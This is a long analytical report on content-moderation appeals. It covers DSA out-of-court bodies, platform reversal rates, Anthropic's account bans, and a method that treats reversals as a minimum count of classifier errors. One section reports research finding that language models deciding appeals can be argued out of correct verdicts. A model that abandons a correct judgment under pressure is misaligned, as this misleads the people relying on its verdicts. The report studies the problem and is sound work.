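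The gap between 93% and 9% almost certainly overstates the effect of access, as Stewart says. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, claimants may drop a case when the evidence shows no wrongdoing, and a strong case is more likely to win disclosure. Only eleven of the resolved cases lacked access, and one person coded them all. Access alone is also not enough to win. The sample included six cases against online platforms that failed even though Stewart judged that the claimants had full access. Stewart attributes these failures to US law, which shields platforms from liability.

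Stewart proposes letting people test altered inputs on the version of the model that decided their case, with a limit of 50 queries. For content moderation, access would be limited or go through a representative. If an organisation had lost the relevant evidence, the loss would count against it, because otherwise it could win by deleting its records.

Appeals Centre Europe already applies a rule of this kind. When it accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the item. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the centre may issue a "default decision" in the user's favour. If the user is complaining that the platform left something up, the centre can view the item through the user's link instead. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it made over 10,200 decisions, of which 7,378 (72%) were defaults. In the remaining cases, its reviewers saw the content and overturned the platform's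 decision 1,714 times and upheld it 1,193 times, so users won 59% of the reviewed cases.

Disputes about suspended accounts fared worst. The body accepted more than 5,000 of them but received the content it needed for a review in fewer than 150. Some platforms said they could not find the post that had led to the suspension, although the user had supplied all the agreed details. Others sent the text of the user's profile instead, which was little help.

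Unlike a court's default judgment, which the court can enforce, a default decision from an out-of-court body does not bind the platform. It also contains no finding about the post that might persuade anyone. The user often stays banned despite winning, and the body says it hears from frustrated users every week.

Platforms have given one serious reason for withholding content, which is user privacy. AFP's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* covers the body's previous report, for November 2024 to August 2025, when it received nothing from YouTube and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. A YouTube spokesperson said that the body had not put in place the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data. This concern is reasonable, since a removed video can show people who have no part in the dispute. But the two sides were able to negotiate and have since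 signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content.

### Do defaults explain why platforms lose?

Platforms lose most of the disputes that out-of-court bodies decide. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the reports of very large platforms for July to December 2025 and found that 6,641 of 7,770 decided disputes, or 85.5%, had gone against the platform. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to get this far, or that platforms may be too lenient when they review their own decisions, but says the data can't show which. Another possible explanation is that platforms lose some disputes by default.

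Let d be the share of decisions that are defaults, all of which the user wins, and let m be the share of reviewed cases that the user wins. Then:

platform's loss rate = d + (1 − d) × m

For Appeals Centre Europe, defaults make up 72% of decisions (d) and m is 59%, so the loss rate is 88%. With the same m, d would have to be about 65% to produce Maynard's 85.5%. The table compares this with the other available figures.

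| Disputes | Platform's loss rate in reviewed cases | Platform's loss rate overall |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% | 88% |
| User Rights, 2025 | 72% | 84% |
| Google services, January to June 2025 | 74% | not available |
| Very large platforms, July to December 2025 | not available | 85.5% |

Eder and colleagues, the source of the User Rights figures, also report that 66% of User Rights' decisions on restricted content that it had expected the platform to supply rested on missing information. Nearly all of those decisions favored the user. The Google figure combines the 66 decisions that went wholly or partly against the company with the 23 that upheld its position. Google counts only decisions on the merits.

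So defaults can explain most of the gap between a loss rate of 60% to 75% and one of 85.5%, but not why platforms also lose more than half of reviewed cases. Maynard's totals do not separate defaults from other decisions, so the match could be a coincidence. But if platforms had left defaults out of their reports, 85.5% would be well above the rate for reviewed cases in every row of the table.

Early concessions may also raise the rate. In 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, the platform reversed its own decision at the outset, before the body had ruled. If platforms report those cases as losses, the total includes reversals that had no independent review.

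The overall rate is an especially poor guide to appeals against account suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe overturned only 35% of the suspensions it could review, compared with 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave something up. About 5,000 of its defaults concerned suspensions. If it had reviewed every default and overturned each type of decision at these rates, platforms would have lost about 47% of all its decisions instead of 88%. The 47% figure is a rough estimate because it relies on few reviewed suspensions, and platforms may have sent the ones they were surest of winning.

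Even the 59% comes from an unusual set of disputes. Three organisations that campaign against or monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 reviewed cases, and won 68% of them. They looked for posts that platforms had wrongly left up, so their success rate reflects how well they chose which posts to dispute.

### Rulings that platforms do not carry out

Google reported that it implemented none of the adverse rulings it received from out-of-court bodies between January and June 2025, on any service. Google reviews each dispute before the body rules, so it may already have corrected the mistakes it accepted, and 169 disputes closed without a ruling. The adverse rulings would then cover only cases where Google had looked again and still disagreed. The DSA permits Google not to implement them, but it is fair to ask what engaging in good faith means if an outside opinion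 never changes the result.

Other platforms vary widely in how often they carry out recommendations. Eder and colleagues report that the final state of the content matched User Rights' recommendation almost 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. A stricter measure is how often users got what they asked for, which was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta.

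Success achieved even less for the three organisations that brought hate speech cases. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on these organisations' disputes, but knows of only a handful that platforms implemented. The Centre says platforms do not consistently report what they did, so the true number may be higher.

### What people who appeal experience

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) compared several forms of appeal with no appeal in a large online experiment, and found that none made people see the decision as more fair, accountable or trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their appeals, participants disputed the decision, but they also objected to the system's inconsistency, the use of automation and the purpose of moderating content at all. A reviewer who considers only whether a post broke a rule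 leaves most of those objections unanswered.

Choosing a different kind of reviewer may not end disputes over legitimacy. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues compared contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022). They concluded that people will challenge the legitimacy of any process because they disagree about outcomes.

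People who have lost real accounts judge appeals more harshly. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, by Are, draws on interviews with 12 marginalised creators in five countries, among them activists, sex workers and sex educators. Instagram and TikTok had removed their content or accounts, and they found the appeals opaque and unjust. The study can show how an appeal goes wrong for people like them, but not how often.

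For *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) held nine workshops asking people from affected groups (artists, LGBTQ+ people and people of colour) how they would redesign the appeals process. The participants' designs called for more representation, better communication and more compassion. The paper describes the case of Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended under its "real name" policy. His appeal succeeded and he got his name back, but he was still dissatisfied, with good reason, because the system went on suspending other Native Americans. Facebook changed the system only after the community had gone to the press.

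These studies measure how users feel about appeals. An appeal that restores a wrongly removed post is useful even if the user who wrote it still distrusts the platform. But an operator cannot assume that adding an appeal form will regain the trust of users affected by its classifier's mistakes.

### When a model decides the appeal

Operators will face financial pressure to let a model decide appeals, especially AI developers, to whom the rule against solely automated decisions often does not apply. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that arguments can lead language models to abandon correct verdicts when asked to reconsider, and that defensive instructions help only partly.

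A model may therefore change its verdict because an appeal contains relevant information, or only because the appellant pressed for a change. The operator can reduce this problem by having the model judge the item again before it sees the appeal. If the model now finds the item harmless, the operator can restore it without relying on the appeal. This would work for the "Memphis" tweets. If the verdict changes only after the model reads the appeal, a human should decide.

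The human reviewer will then need evidence from outside the appeal, such as proof that the doctor is a doctor. The history teacher's case is easier, because the reviewer can look at her other posts or at the course she says the clip belongs to. Both would wait longer than someone whose item is plainly harmless, which puts honest users at a disadvantage when their defence depends on context.

An operator that wants the model to decide these cases too should first test it on appeals against verdicts known to be correct, because a model can judge an item accurately at first and still reverse its verdict too easily when somebody objects.

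## What published appeal figures show

Companies that publish appeal figures report reversing between about 3% and about 94% of the decisions that users appeal. The range is wide partly because these companies restrict different things, from product listings to whole accounts, and partly because they count appeals differently.

### The European totals

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (February 2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the DSA began to apply, and that platforms have reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Few of these appeals can have depended on the law, because in the first half of 2025 platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions. A reversal therefore normally means that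 the platform now interprets its own rule, or the item, differently.

Platforms have had to use common reporting templates since July 2025. In the first reports in this format, for July to December 2025, Maynard found that very large platforms had fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they ruled on (39.1%). This doesn't establish a rise from the Commission's earlier figure of 30%. The Commission gave no breakdown by platform, so the two totals may cover different mixes of services, and they may count partial reversals differently.

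A few companies determine the overall rate. TikTok alone decided about a third of the complaints. Without it, the rate falls to 35.5%, and Maynard concludes that the high rate is not peculiar to one platform. That conclusion is reasonable but limited, since leaving out YouTube instead of TikTok raises the rate to about 44%.

The total also leaves out Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints and published no outcomes. The DSA's complaint rules do not cover search engines, which probably explains the missing outcomes. The overall rate would be 28% if Google had rejected all of those complaints and 56% if it had granted them all.

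Almost all of these disputes end inside the company. Users took only 14,989 disputes to out-of-court bodies in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided.

The reports for the first half of 2026 came out in August. Social Media Today's summary of TikTok's report covers enforcement and staffing, not appeals. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review. It had 3,738 moderators for the EU, 64 more than in late 2025 but 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024.

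TikTok had roughly 3,670 moderators in late 2025, so 15.4 million complaints in six months come to about 4,200 per moderator, or 34 per working day. A person could look at 34 short videos in a day, but the same moderators also review new posts and user reports. Unless TikTok has many other people handling complaints, most reviews must be quick or rely heavily on software.

### Which appeals succeed

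Google's report for January to June 2025 is useful because it lists several kinds of verdict separately for one company. The table leaves out complaints that closed without a decision.

| Subject of the complaint | Complaints decided | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping listings and advertisements | 1.82 million | 73% |
| Maps contributions, such as reviews and photos | 2.12 million | 61% |
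| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.44 million | 56% |
| Advertisements on YouTube | 1.71 million | 36% |
| Google Play, excluding advertisements | 0.02 million | 29% |
| Several services at once, mostly account terminations | 0.57 million | 7% |

Reversals seem to depend heavily on the kind of sanction. Most of the YouTube reversals in the table concerned limits on how much a creator could earn from a video. Google calls these reversals an expected outcome and encourages creators to complain if they think its systems made a mistake. It can be relaxed about these cases because wrongly restoring advertising to a video does limited harm.

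Google terminates accounts for egregious content, such as child abuse material, or for repeated violations. It may have stronger evidence before it acts, and it has more to lose from letting the wrong person back in. Either factor would lower the reversal rate, and the published figures don't show which matters more.

Online shops have some of the highest reversal rates. According to Maynard, in the second half of 2025 SHEIN reversed its decision in 93.5% of complaints, Google Shopping in 90.3% and Amazon in 67.1%. A seller can often settle a dispute by providing something the classifier never had, such as a certificate or a corrected product description. The history teacher whose clip of a Nazi rally was removed has a harder task, because she needs the reviewer to accept her account of its purpose.

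Reversal rates also depend on how a platform counts items that were corrected before review. A developer might remove a banned feature from an app, appeal, and get the app back even though the original decision was right. Google puts such cases in a category called "decision omitted", along with withdrawn complaints and others that need no decision. Of the 32,968 complaints closed on Google Play, excluding advertisements, 8,276 were in this category and 7,179 led to reversals. The reversal rate is 29% if the category is excluded and 22% if it is included. It would be 47% if every omitted case were a corrected app and Google counted it as a reversal.

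A platform can also change its reversal rate by being more generous on appeal. If it decided to restore any post on a first appeal from an account with a clean record, the rate would jump even though its classifier had not changed. If it became stricter when short of reviewers, the rate would fall. Companies seldom publish the standard they apply, so an outsider who sees only the rate cannot tell a generous reviewer from a poor classifier.

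The people who appeal are also an unusual group. Users in the EU appealed fewer than 7 in every 10,000 automated actions on Google Shopping. Sellers presumably appeal when the listing is worth money and they expect to win, which would help explain a success rate above 70%. But rare appeals aren't always strong ones, as figures from the large social networks show.

The next table shows each network's complaints in late 2025 divided by the number of times it enforced its terms on its own initiative. The enforcement counts come from the platforms' reports, as collected in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026).

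| Service | Complaints | Reversal rate | Complaints per 100 enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% | 6.0 |
| Instagram | 8.7 million | 39.9% | 15.5 |
| YouTube, including advertisements | 7.0 million | 9.6% | 9.0 |
| Facebook | 6.6 million | 30.1% | 3.9 |
| Snapchat | 0.13 million | 11.8% | 0.7 |

Fewer Snapchat users appeal than Instagram users, and those who do win far less often. If people mostly appealed when they had a good case, Snapchat's appellants should win more often. Comparing Instagram with Facebook is cleaner, because Meta moderates both with the same guidelines, procedures and staff. Instagram users appeal four times as often per moderation action as Facebook users, and succeed more often. This may be because more Instagram users depend on their accounts for income, but the totals aren't enough to confirm that.

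Nearly all complaints come from people whose own content or account a platform has restricted. In early 2025, complaints from people whose reports Google had rejected made up 4% of the total for Shopping, 1% for YouTube excluding advertisements and 0.3% for Maps excluding advertisements. So published reversal rates almost entirely reflect disputes over removals, payment limits and bans.

Appeals by reporters can be very few, and their success rate can depend heavily on which appeals are counted. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, which covers its social network Tumblr, lists 153 appeals in late 2025. Automattic approved one, rejected eight and classed 144 as invalid because they did not contest a decision on an earlier report. The success rate is 0.7% if all 153 are counted, or 11% if only the nine valid appeals are.

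### YouTube in the two halves of 2025

Google counted 0.49 million complaints about YouTube in the first half of 2025. It reversed its original decision in 56% of the complaints it ruled on, or 51% counting those that closed without a ruling. For the second half of the year, Maynard's table shows 7.0 million complaints and a reversal rate of 9.6%.

Some of this comes from differences in counting. Google's earlier report put advertisements on YouTube in a separate row, while Maynard adds a service's advertising files to its other files when the company gives no overall total. The fair comparison is therefore between the last two rows here.

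| YouTube complaints | Received | Reversed | Rejected | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025, without advertisements | 0.49 million | 0.25 million | 0.19 million | 56% |
| January to June 2025, with advertisements | 2.2 million | 0.87 million | 1.29 million | 40% |
| July to December 2025, with advertisements | 7.0 million | about 0.67 million | about 6.3 million | 9.6% |

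Advertising explains the difference between 56% and 40%, but not the fall from 40% to 9.6% or why complaints more than tripled.

Reversals fell by about a fifth, while rejections rose almost fivefold, an increase of about 5 million. Most of the fall in the reversal rate must come from a large new group of complaints that failed, because the total would have stayed near 2.2 million if Google had only become stricter with the same stream of complaints.

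Several things could explain that group. Google may have started counting some requests that it previously left out of its complaint figures. It may have introduced a new kind of enforcement that people often disputed without success. Or users, including advertisers, may have sent a large number of hopeless or repeated appeals.

Some evidence supports the last explanation. YouTube reported 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the second half of the year, whereas Google had said in its previous report that YouTube did not restrict users' ability to complain. But the same pattern would appear if YouTube had only started labelling complaints as unfounded. Maynard's row also combines videos and advertisements, so it doesn't show which drove the increase.

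Google Shopping's reversal rate moved the other way, rising from 73% to 90% between the same two periods, while the number of complaints grew by only about a fifth. Google warns in its report that changes to a service, outside events and differences in reporting periods can all affect comparisons over time. There is no good evidence that YouTube's verdicts became much better or Shopping's much worse, although the two rates taken at face value would suggest both.

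### How far the reports can be compared

The common templates were supposed to solve part of this problem. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, they enable "consistent and comparable reporting across platforms". Trujillo and colleagues tested this claim for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, using the same late-2025 reports that Maynard added up.

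Platforms publish much of their moderation data twice, as totals in their reports and as individual statements of reasons in the DSA Transparency Database, a public collection run by the European Commission. The two sources should agree, so Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with 630 million database entries.

They found problems at all eight platforms. Facebook's report counted 172 million actions taken on its own initiative to enforce its terms, reasonably close to the 184 million in the database. LinkedIn reported 4.0 million such actions, but the database had 0.15 million. YouTube, excluding advertisements, reported 30 million, compared with 0.17 million in the database. X reported 20.9 million, but the database had no matching entries.

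Measures of classifier accuracy are also hard to compare. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for content from users and 99.96% for advertisements. Taken literally, the first figure would mean that its systems miss almost every violation in ordinary videos. It seems much more likely that Google used a different method to calculate each figure. Facebook reported a recall of 52%, which may be based on a third method.

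Trujillo and colleagues scored the reports from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Facebook, Instagram and X shared the top score of 4.67, while YouTube came last with 3.5, partly because it split advertisements into separate files. X's database entries scored only 1, so a platform can publish a well-completed report even when its individual records are nearly useless.

The study's five main tests cover user numbers, delays in submitting statements of reasons, automation, enforcement on a platform's own initiative and action on reports from others. The study casts doubt on any estimate of how often people appeal, but because none of its main tests covers complaints, it doesn't show that the reversal rates are wrong.

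Snapchat's report, for example, gives 19.8 million enforcement actions, including those that followed reports of illegal content, or 0.7 complaints per 100 actions. The database holds about 2.4 million actions, which raises the ratio to 5.3. Depending on which official count is used, Snapchat's users are either very unlikely to appeal or about as likely to appeal as TikTok's. The earlier table uses the reports' enforcement counts because they are closer to complete for most of these networks, but the ratios for Snapchat and YouTube are unreliable.

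Changes in method also make an individual company's figures hard to compare over time. Snap's *Transparency Hub* says the company updated several of its calculation and classification methods to fit the new templates, which affects its earlier figures. Its 11.8% reversal rate for late 2025 may not measure the same thing as a rate from a year earlier.

Meta has promised to add a text box and attachments to its appeal form, which may cause the next break in its figures. Some people who would have lost because the reviewer lacked context should then win, but having to explain their case might put others off appealing. If Meta's reversal rate changes in 2027, a change in its classifiers will be only one possible reason.

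### Account bans at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes worldwide figures for banned accounts every six months. For January to June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The earliest comparable figures, from Anthropic (2025), cover the second half of 2024.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
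|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the latest period, bans and appeals both grew almost eightfold, while reversals grew about 25-fold. At the previous reversal rate of 3.3%, 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 reversals. Anthropic made 29,000 more than that and doesn't explain why on its page.

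More enforcement does not by itself make appeals more successful. TikTok (2025) reported that appeals grew where enforcement grew in the first half of 2025, but success rates stayed broadly stable across its policies. Anthropic's appeals also kept pace with its bans, so something other than the amount of enforcement must have changed.

The obvious explanation is that Anthropic's detection became less precise. Its bans rose from 1.45 million to 11.4 million in six months, so it may well have lowered a threshold or introduced a system with little exposure to unusual but harmless users. In that case, the higher rate would reflect a real increase in the share of wrongful bans.

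A single batch of mistaken bans would have the same effect, though. One faulty rule might ban many harmless accounts, and 30,000 of their owners might appeal successfully. If the other 368,000 appeals succeeded at the old rate of 3.3%, there would be about 42,000 successful appeals in total. Fewer than 8% of appeals would then account for the entire rise, with the rest of the system working as before.

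The reasons for bans may also have changed. In its figures for the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy. For the second half, Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Someone banned for appearing to be in an unsupported country may be able to disprove this with a document, while a dispute about the user's intent is harder to win. But the added grounds were already included when the rate was 3.3%, so they can explain the later rise only if bans on those grounds became much more common in 2026.

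The review process may have changed instead. Anthropic could have hired more reviewers, given them better records or told them to restore accounts in doubtful cases. Any of these would increase reversals even if the bans were just as accurate.

The reversal rate in the last column of the table is also only approximate, because Anthropic's figures include the numbers of appeals and reversals but not the number of appeals decided. Some of the 42,000 reversals may belong to appeals from 2025, and some of the 398,000 appeals may still have been undecided in July 2026. If 100,000 appeals were undecided and all the reversals concerned appeals from 2026, for example, the true rate would be 14%.

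The closest European comparison is Google's 7% rate for complaints that mostly concerned account terminations. Anthropic's rate was below that in 2024 and 2025 and is now above it. Both companies' rates are far from those for product listings and payment limits, which suggests that the type of sanction affects the rate more than whether the company runs a social network or an AI model. Two companies are too few to be sure, and Google's figure covers only users in the EU.

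Anthropic's separate DSA report covers only part of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025, so its figures cannot be compared directly with the worldwide half-year figures in the table.

The worldwide appeal figures cover only banned accounts, not blocked requests. The doctor whose question about snake venom was blocked kept her account, so the figures don't include her, even if she reported the mistake through the feedback button.

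## What reversed appeals prove about a classifier's errors

The number of reversed appeals sets a minimum on how many errors a classifier made. If a platform admits on appeal that 47,000 of its removals broke its own rules, then at least 47,000 removals were wrong, however many people appealed. The reversal rate is less useful. It does not show how often the classifier is wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people it affected.

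### Why the reversal rate misleads

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing in the DSA's data to a "self-graded error rate", and at least one platform has used it that way. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023) defined the accuracy of its automated moderation as the proportion of videos and ads that users appealed and TikTok did not reinstate. That came to about 94%, and TikTok gave the other 6% as its error rate. Read literally, this definition excludes every removal that nobody appealed.

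The table uses Facebook's EU counts for January to June 2025, from Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

| Rule | Removals | Appeals per 100 removals | Reversal rate | Restored items per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.58 million | 2.6 | 93.6% | 2.5 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 21.4 | 11.6% | 2.5 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 million | 23.0 | 17.3% | 4.0 |
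| Fraud and deception | 0.59 million | 23.8 | 54.0% | 12.8 |

Facebook restored the same share of removals under its cybersecurity and hateful conduct rules, but the reversal rate on appeal was about eight times as high for cybersecurity, which makes enforcement of that rule look much worse. The rates differ because few people appealed cybersecurity removals and nearly all of them won, while hateful conduct removals drew many appeals that mostly failed. We can't tell from either the reversal rate or the share restored how many people who didn't appeal had a good case.

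Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, points out that willingness to appeal varies among people and groups. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy takes this as a sign that wrongful removals rose at least somewhat, but says nobody can calculate Meta's precision from it. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook told the company to publish reversal rates, but not as its only public measure of accuracy.

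A change to the appeal form can also change the reversal rate. In a field experiment on Reddit, *AppealMod* (2023) asked banned users for more information before a moderator saw their appeals. Many users gave up, so moderators saw only 30% of the initial appeals, but the moderators granted about as many as in the control group. If moderators in the control group had granted 20 of 100 appeals, they would have granted 20 of 30 with the longer form, and the reversal rate would have risen from 20% to 67% with no change in the bans.

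### A minimum number of mistakes

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, avoid this problem by using reversals as a lower limit. Take a defined group of automated removals, and let:

- D be the number of removals;
- R be the number that the platform reversed on appeal;
- F be the number that were wrong under the platform's own rules, which nobody knows;
- ε be the share of the reversals that did not correct a real error.

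Each genuine reversal identifies a different wrongful removal, so there must be at least as many wrongful removals as genuine reversals:

F ≥ (1 − ε)R

Now suppose the platform has declared an error budget b, the largest share of its removals that it will allow to be wrong. A precision target of 97% gives a budget of 3%. The platform has missed its target if

(1 − ε)R / D > b

In the paper's example, a platform makes 1,000,000 removals and reverses 47,000 of them. Its error budget is 3%, or 30,000 mistakes. If every reversal was genuine, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, and the platform exceeded its budget. The reversals show this unless at least 17,000 of them were not genuine, so the break-even value of ε is 17,000/47,000, or 36.2%.

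The minimum number of mistakes does not depend on how many appeals were filed. It would be the same whether the 47,000 reversals came from 60,000 appeals, a reversal rate of 78%, or from 400,000, a rate of 12%.

The argument depends on four assumptions:

- Every reversal concerns one of the D removals, and the platform counts it only once.
- The second reviewer had the same evidence as the classifier, used the same version of the rule and applied it equally strictly.
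- The reviewer was right to reverse, except in the share of cases that ε covers.
- The platform set its target before it knew the results, and meant the target to apply to this group of removals. A long-run average or an aspiration would not do.

The second assumption excludes many successful appeals by honest users. Twitter's suspensions over the word "Memphis" satisfy it, because a reviewer could see the mistake in the tweet itself. If the network restores the history teacher's rally clip only after she describes her course, the reversal does not count, since her explanation was new evidence. A reversal also does not count if a reviewer clears the doctor's snakebite question in September under a rule that Anthropic relaxed in August. ε could be very large for shops that reinstate a listing once the seller sends a certificate. Meta's promised text box and attachments will probably raise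 ε on Facebook and Instagram too.

Agarwal and colleagues work for Meta. Their paper is theoretical, and they did not test the method on any platform's records. Their employer matters little for the proof, which is short enough for anyone to check. It matters more when they suggest that the break-even value will usually be high enough for a platform to act without measuring ε, an empirical claim that Meta has the data to test.

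When a platform restores more posts than its classifier's published precision implies were wrongly removed, the most likely explanation is that the two counts cover different removals. A log of restored posts may mix successful appeals with bulk corrections, restorations required by law, and posts restored after engineers withdrew a faulty classifier. Anyone comparing the counts should rule this out before blaming the classifier. A mismatch would still matter, because it would mean that the platform could not identify which removals its published precision describes.

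### Few appeals, late appeals and clean results

If only one in ten wrongly affected users appeals, R will be at most about a tenth of F. The check is then less likely to reveal a missed target, but it still cannot wrongly show a miss when the platform met its target. Selection among appellants only lowers the minimum that R sets for F, though it would make an estimate of F unreliable.

A count of reversals taken halfway through the appeal period is also a valid minimum, because late appeals can only add to it. A platform heading for 47,000 reversals passes 30,000 when about 64% of them have arrived, and one heading for 150,000 passes it at 20%. The DSA gives users at least six months to complain, but a regulator with the right records could find a serious failure sooner. It could also check the count every day without raising the risk of a false alarm, because the count involves no random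 sampling.

A reversal count below the budget doesn't prove that the classifier's errors are within it. Suppose the platform reverses 5,000 of its million removals. The true number of wrongful removals might be 5,000 or 500,000. Few people may have known they could appeal, or the reviewers may have learned the same mistaken reading of the rule as the classifier and rejected appeals that should have succeeded.

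Sometimes the check cannot find a violation, however bad the classifier is. If users can appeal only 20,000 of the million removals, reversals cannot exceed 2% of removals, so they cannot show that the classifier exceeded a 3% error budget. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such cases as uninformative instead of clean. They add that the method gives less protection to groups who appeal less.

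Researchers might estimate the total number of errors from the overlap between those that appeals reveal and those that an expert audit finds. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by trapping twice and counting the animals caught both times. But people are more likely to appeal obvious mistakes, and auditors are more likely to notice them, so the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.

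The same reasoning gives a minimum for missed violations. If a platform leaves an item up and later removes it because of a report, on the same evidence and under the same rule, it has admitted a false negative. With 1,000,000 removals and 140,000 such admissions, recall cannot exceed 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7%, so it cannot meet a 95% target. The removal count must include violations of that kind that the platform takes down by any route, or the calculated limit will be too low.

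In practice, the ceiling on recall may be too high to be useful. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 190,252 posts after people complained about its decisions to leave them up, and 23.8 million on its own initiative. Those complaints alone show only that recall was at most about 99%. Facebook reported a recall of 52% for the following six months.

### Comparing reversals with an audit

Platforms usually measure precision by having experts re-examine a random sample of removals, which gives an estimate with a confidence interval. If the experts find that precision is at least 97.5%, then at most 25,000 of a million removals were wrong. An alarm that goes off when genuine reversals exceed that limit does not measure the quality of moderation, as Agarwal and colleagues found after building one.

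If the audit's upper limit is correct, the number of wrongful removals is below it, and so is the number of genuine reversals, which cannot be larger. Reversals can exceed the limit only if the audit's interval missed the true number of wrongful removals or one of the assumptions failed. At a one-sided confidence level of 97.5%, the probability that the interval missed is at most 2.5%, however good or bad the moderation is.

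A hypothetical platform whose classifier deteriorates shows why this matters. The table assumes 1,000,000 removals in each period and no false reversals.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Audit's upper limit | 25,000 | 110,000 |
| Reversals | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Do reversals exceed the audit's limit? | No | No |
| Do reversals exceed a fixed 3% budget? | No | Yes |

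The classifier now makes five times as many mistakes, and the audit has measured this correctly. The increase triggers an alarm when compared with the fixed budget, but not when compared with the audit's limit, because that limit rose with the mistakes.

An alarm from the audit comparison would still be worth investigating, because it could expose a biased sample or badly matched records. But a platform that runs the comparison separately for many rules and languages should expect some false alarms. If 100 independent comparisons each had the maximum 2.5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 92%, although Agarwal and colleagues expect the real risk to be much lower. Using the audit's central estimate instead of its upper limit would make the comparison sensitive to quality again, but it would also cause a false alarm about half the time when reversals and wrongful removals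 are equal in number.

### A minimum for Anthropic's bans

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million bans and 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026, so R/D is 0.37%. If each reversal correctly overturned one of those bans, at least 0.37% of the bans were wrong, and precision was at most 99.63%.

The page gives no error budget to compare this with. If Anthropic had promised that no more than 0.1% of its bans would be wrong, it would have missed that target unless at least about 73% of the reversals were not genuine. The reversals would not have shown that Anthropic broke a promise of 0.5%, but it could still have done so.

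The 0.37% is approximate because Anthropic's half-yearly totals do not link reversals to bans. It may include reversals of 2025 bans, which would make it too high, and miss reversals of June bans that came in July or later, which would make it too low. Combining the four half-years since July 2024 reduces this problem, because the only reversals wrongly counted are those of bans from before that date. Those periods had 46,200 reversals and 14.6 million bans, a rate of 0.32%. Neither figure adjusts for accounts that Anthropic restored because the user supplied new evidence.

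The actual number of wrongful bans may be far higher than the minimum. If the error rate for all bans matched the 10.6% of appeals that succeeded, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong, nearly 29 times the minimum. Anthropic's figures don't show which number is closer to the truth.

### How attackers and operators distort the count

An attacker who gets harmful material restored on appeal adds one to R even though the original removal was correct, which raises ε. Suppose attackers won 20,000 of the 47,000 reversals in the paper's example. Only 27,000 would be genuine, and the minimum would fall to 2.7%, within the budget. A platform that had assumed an ε of 10% would calculate 4.2% and wrongly conclude that it had exceeded its budget.

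This also lets a platform with a poor classifier blame its reversals on attackers. Agarwal and colleagues suggest testing such a claim by having reviewers judge a random sample of successful appeals again by the original standard, without knowing how the appeals ended. If they see only what the classifier saw, an invented story about a university course cannot influence them. The platform would have to repeat this for different rules and languages, because an average ε for the whole service could hide a successful attack on one part of it.

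Hostile appeals that fail distort the count much less. If most of the extra complaints that YouTube rejected in late 2025 were junk, they did not change R/D unless overloaded reviewers began rejecting good appeals as well.

The operator can distort the count more simply by granting fewer appeals. If the platform in the example refused half of the appeals it would otherwise have granted, R would fall to 23,500 and the minimum to 2.35%. The platform would no longer appear to have missed its target, but its classifier would be just as bad and 23,500 more people would be left with the original verdict. Under TikTok's 2023 definition, a platform that refused every appeal would count as 100% accurate. Out-of-court bodies could expose some wrongful refusals, but very few disputes reach them.

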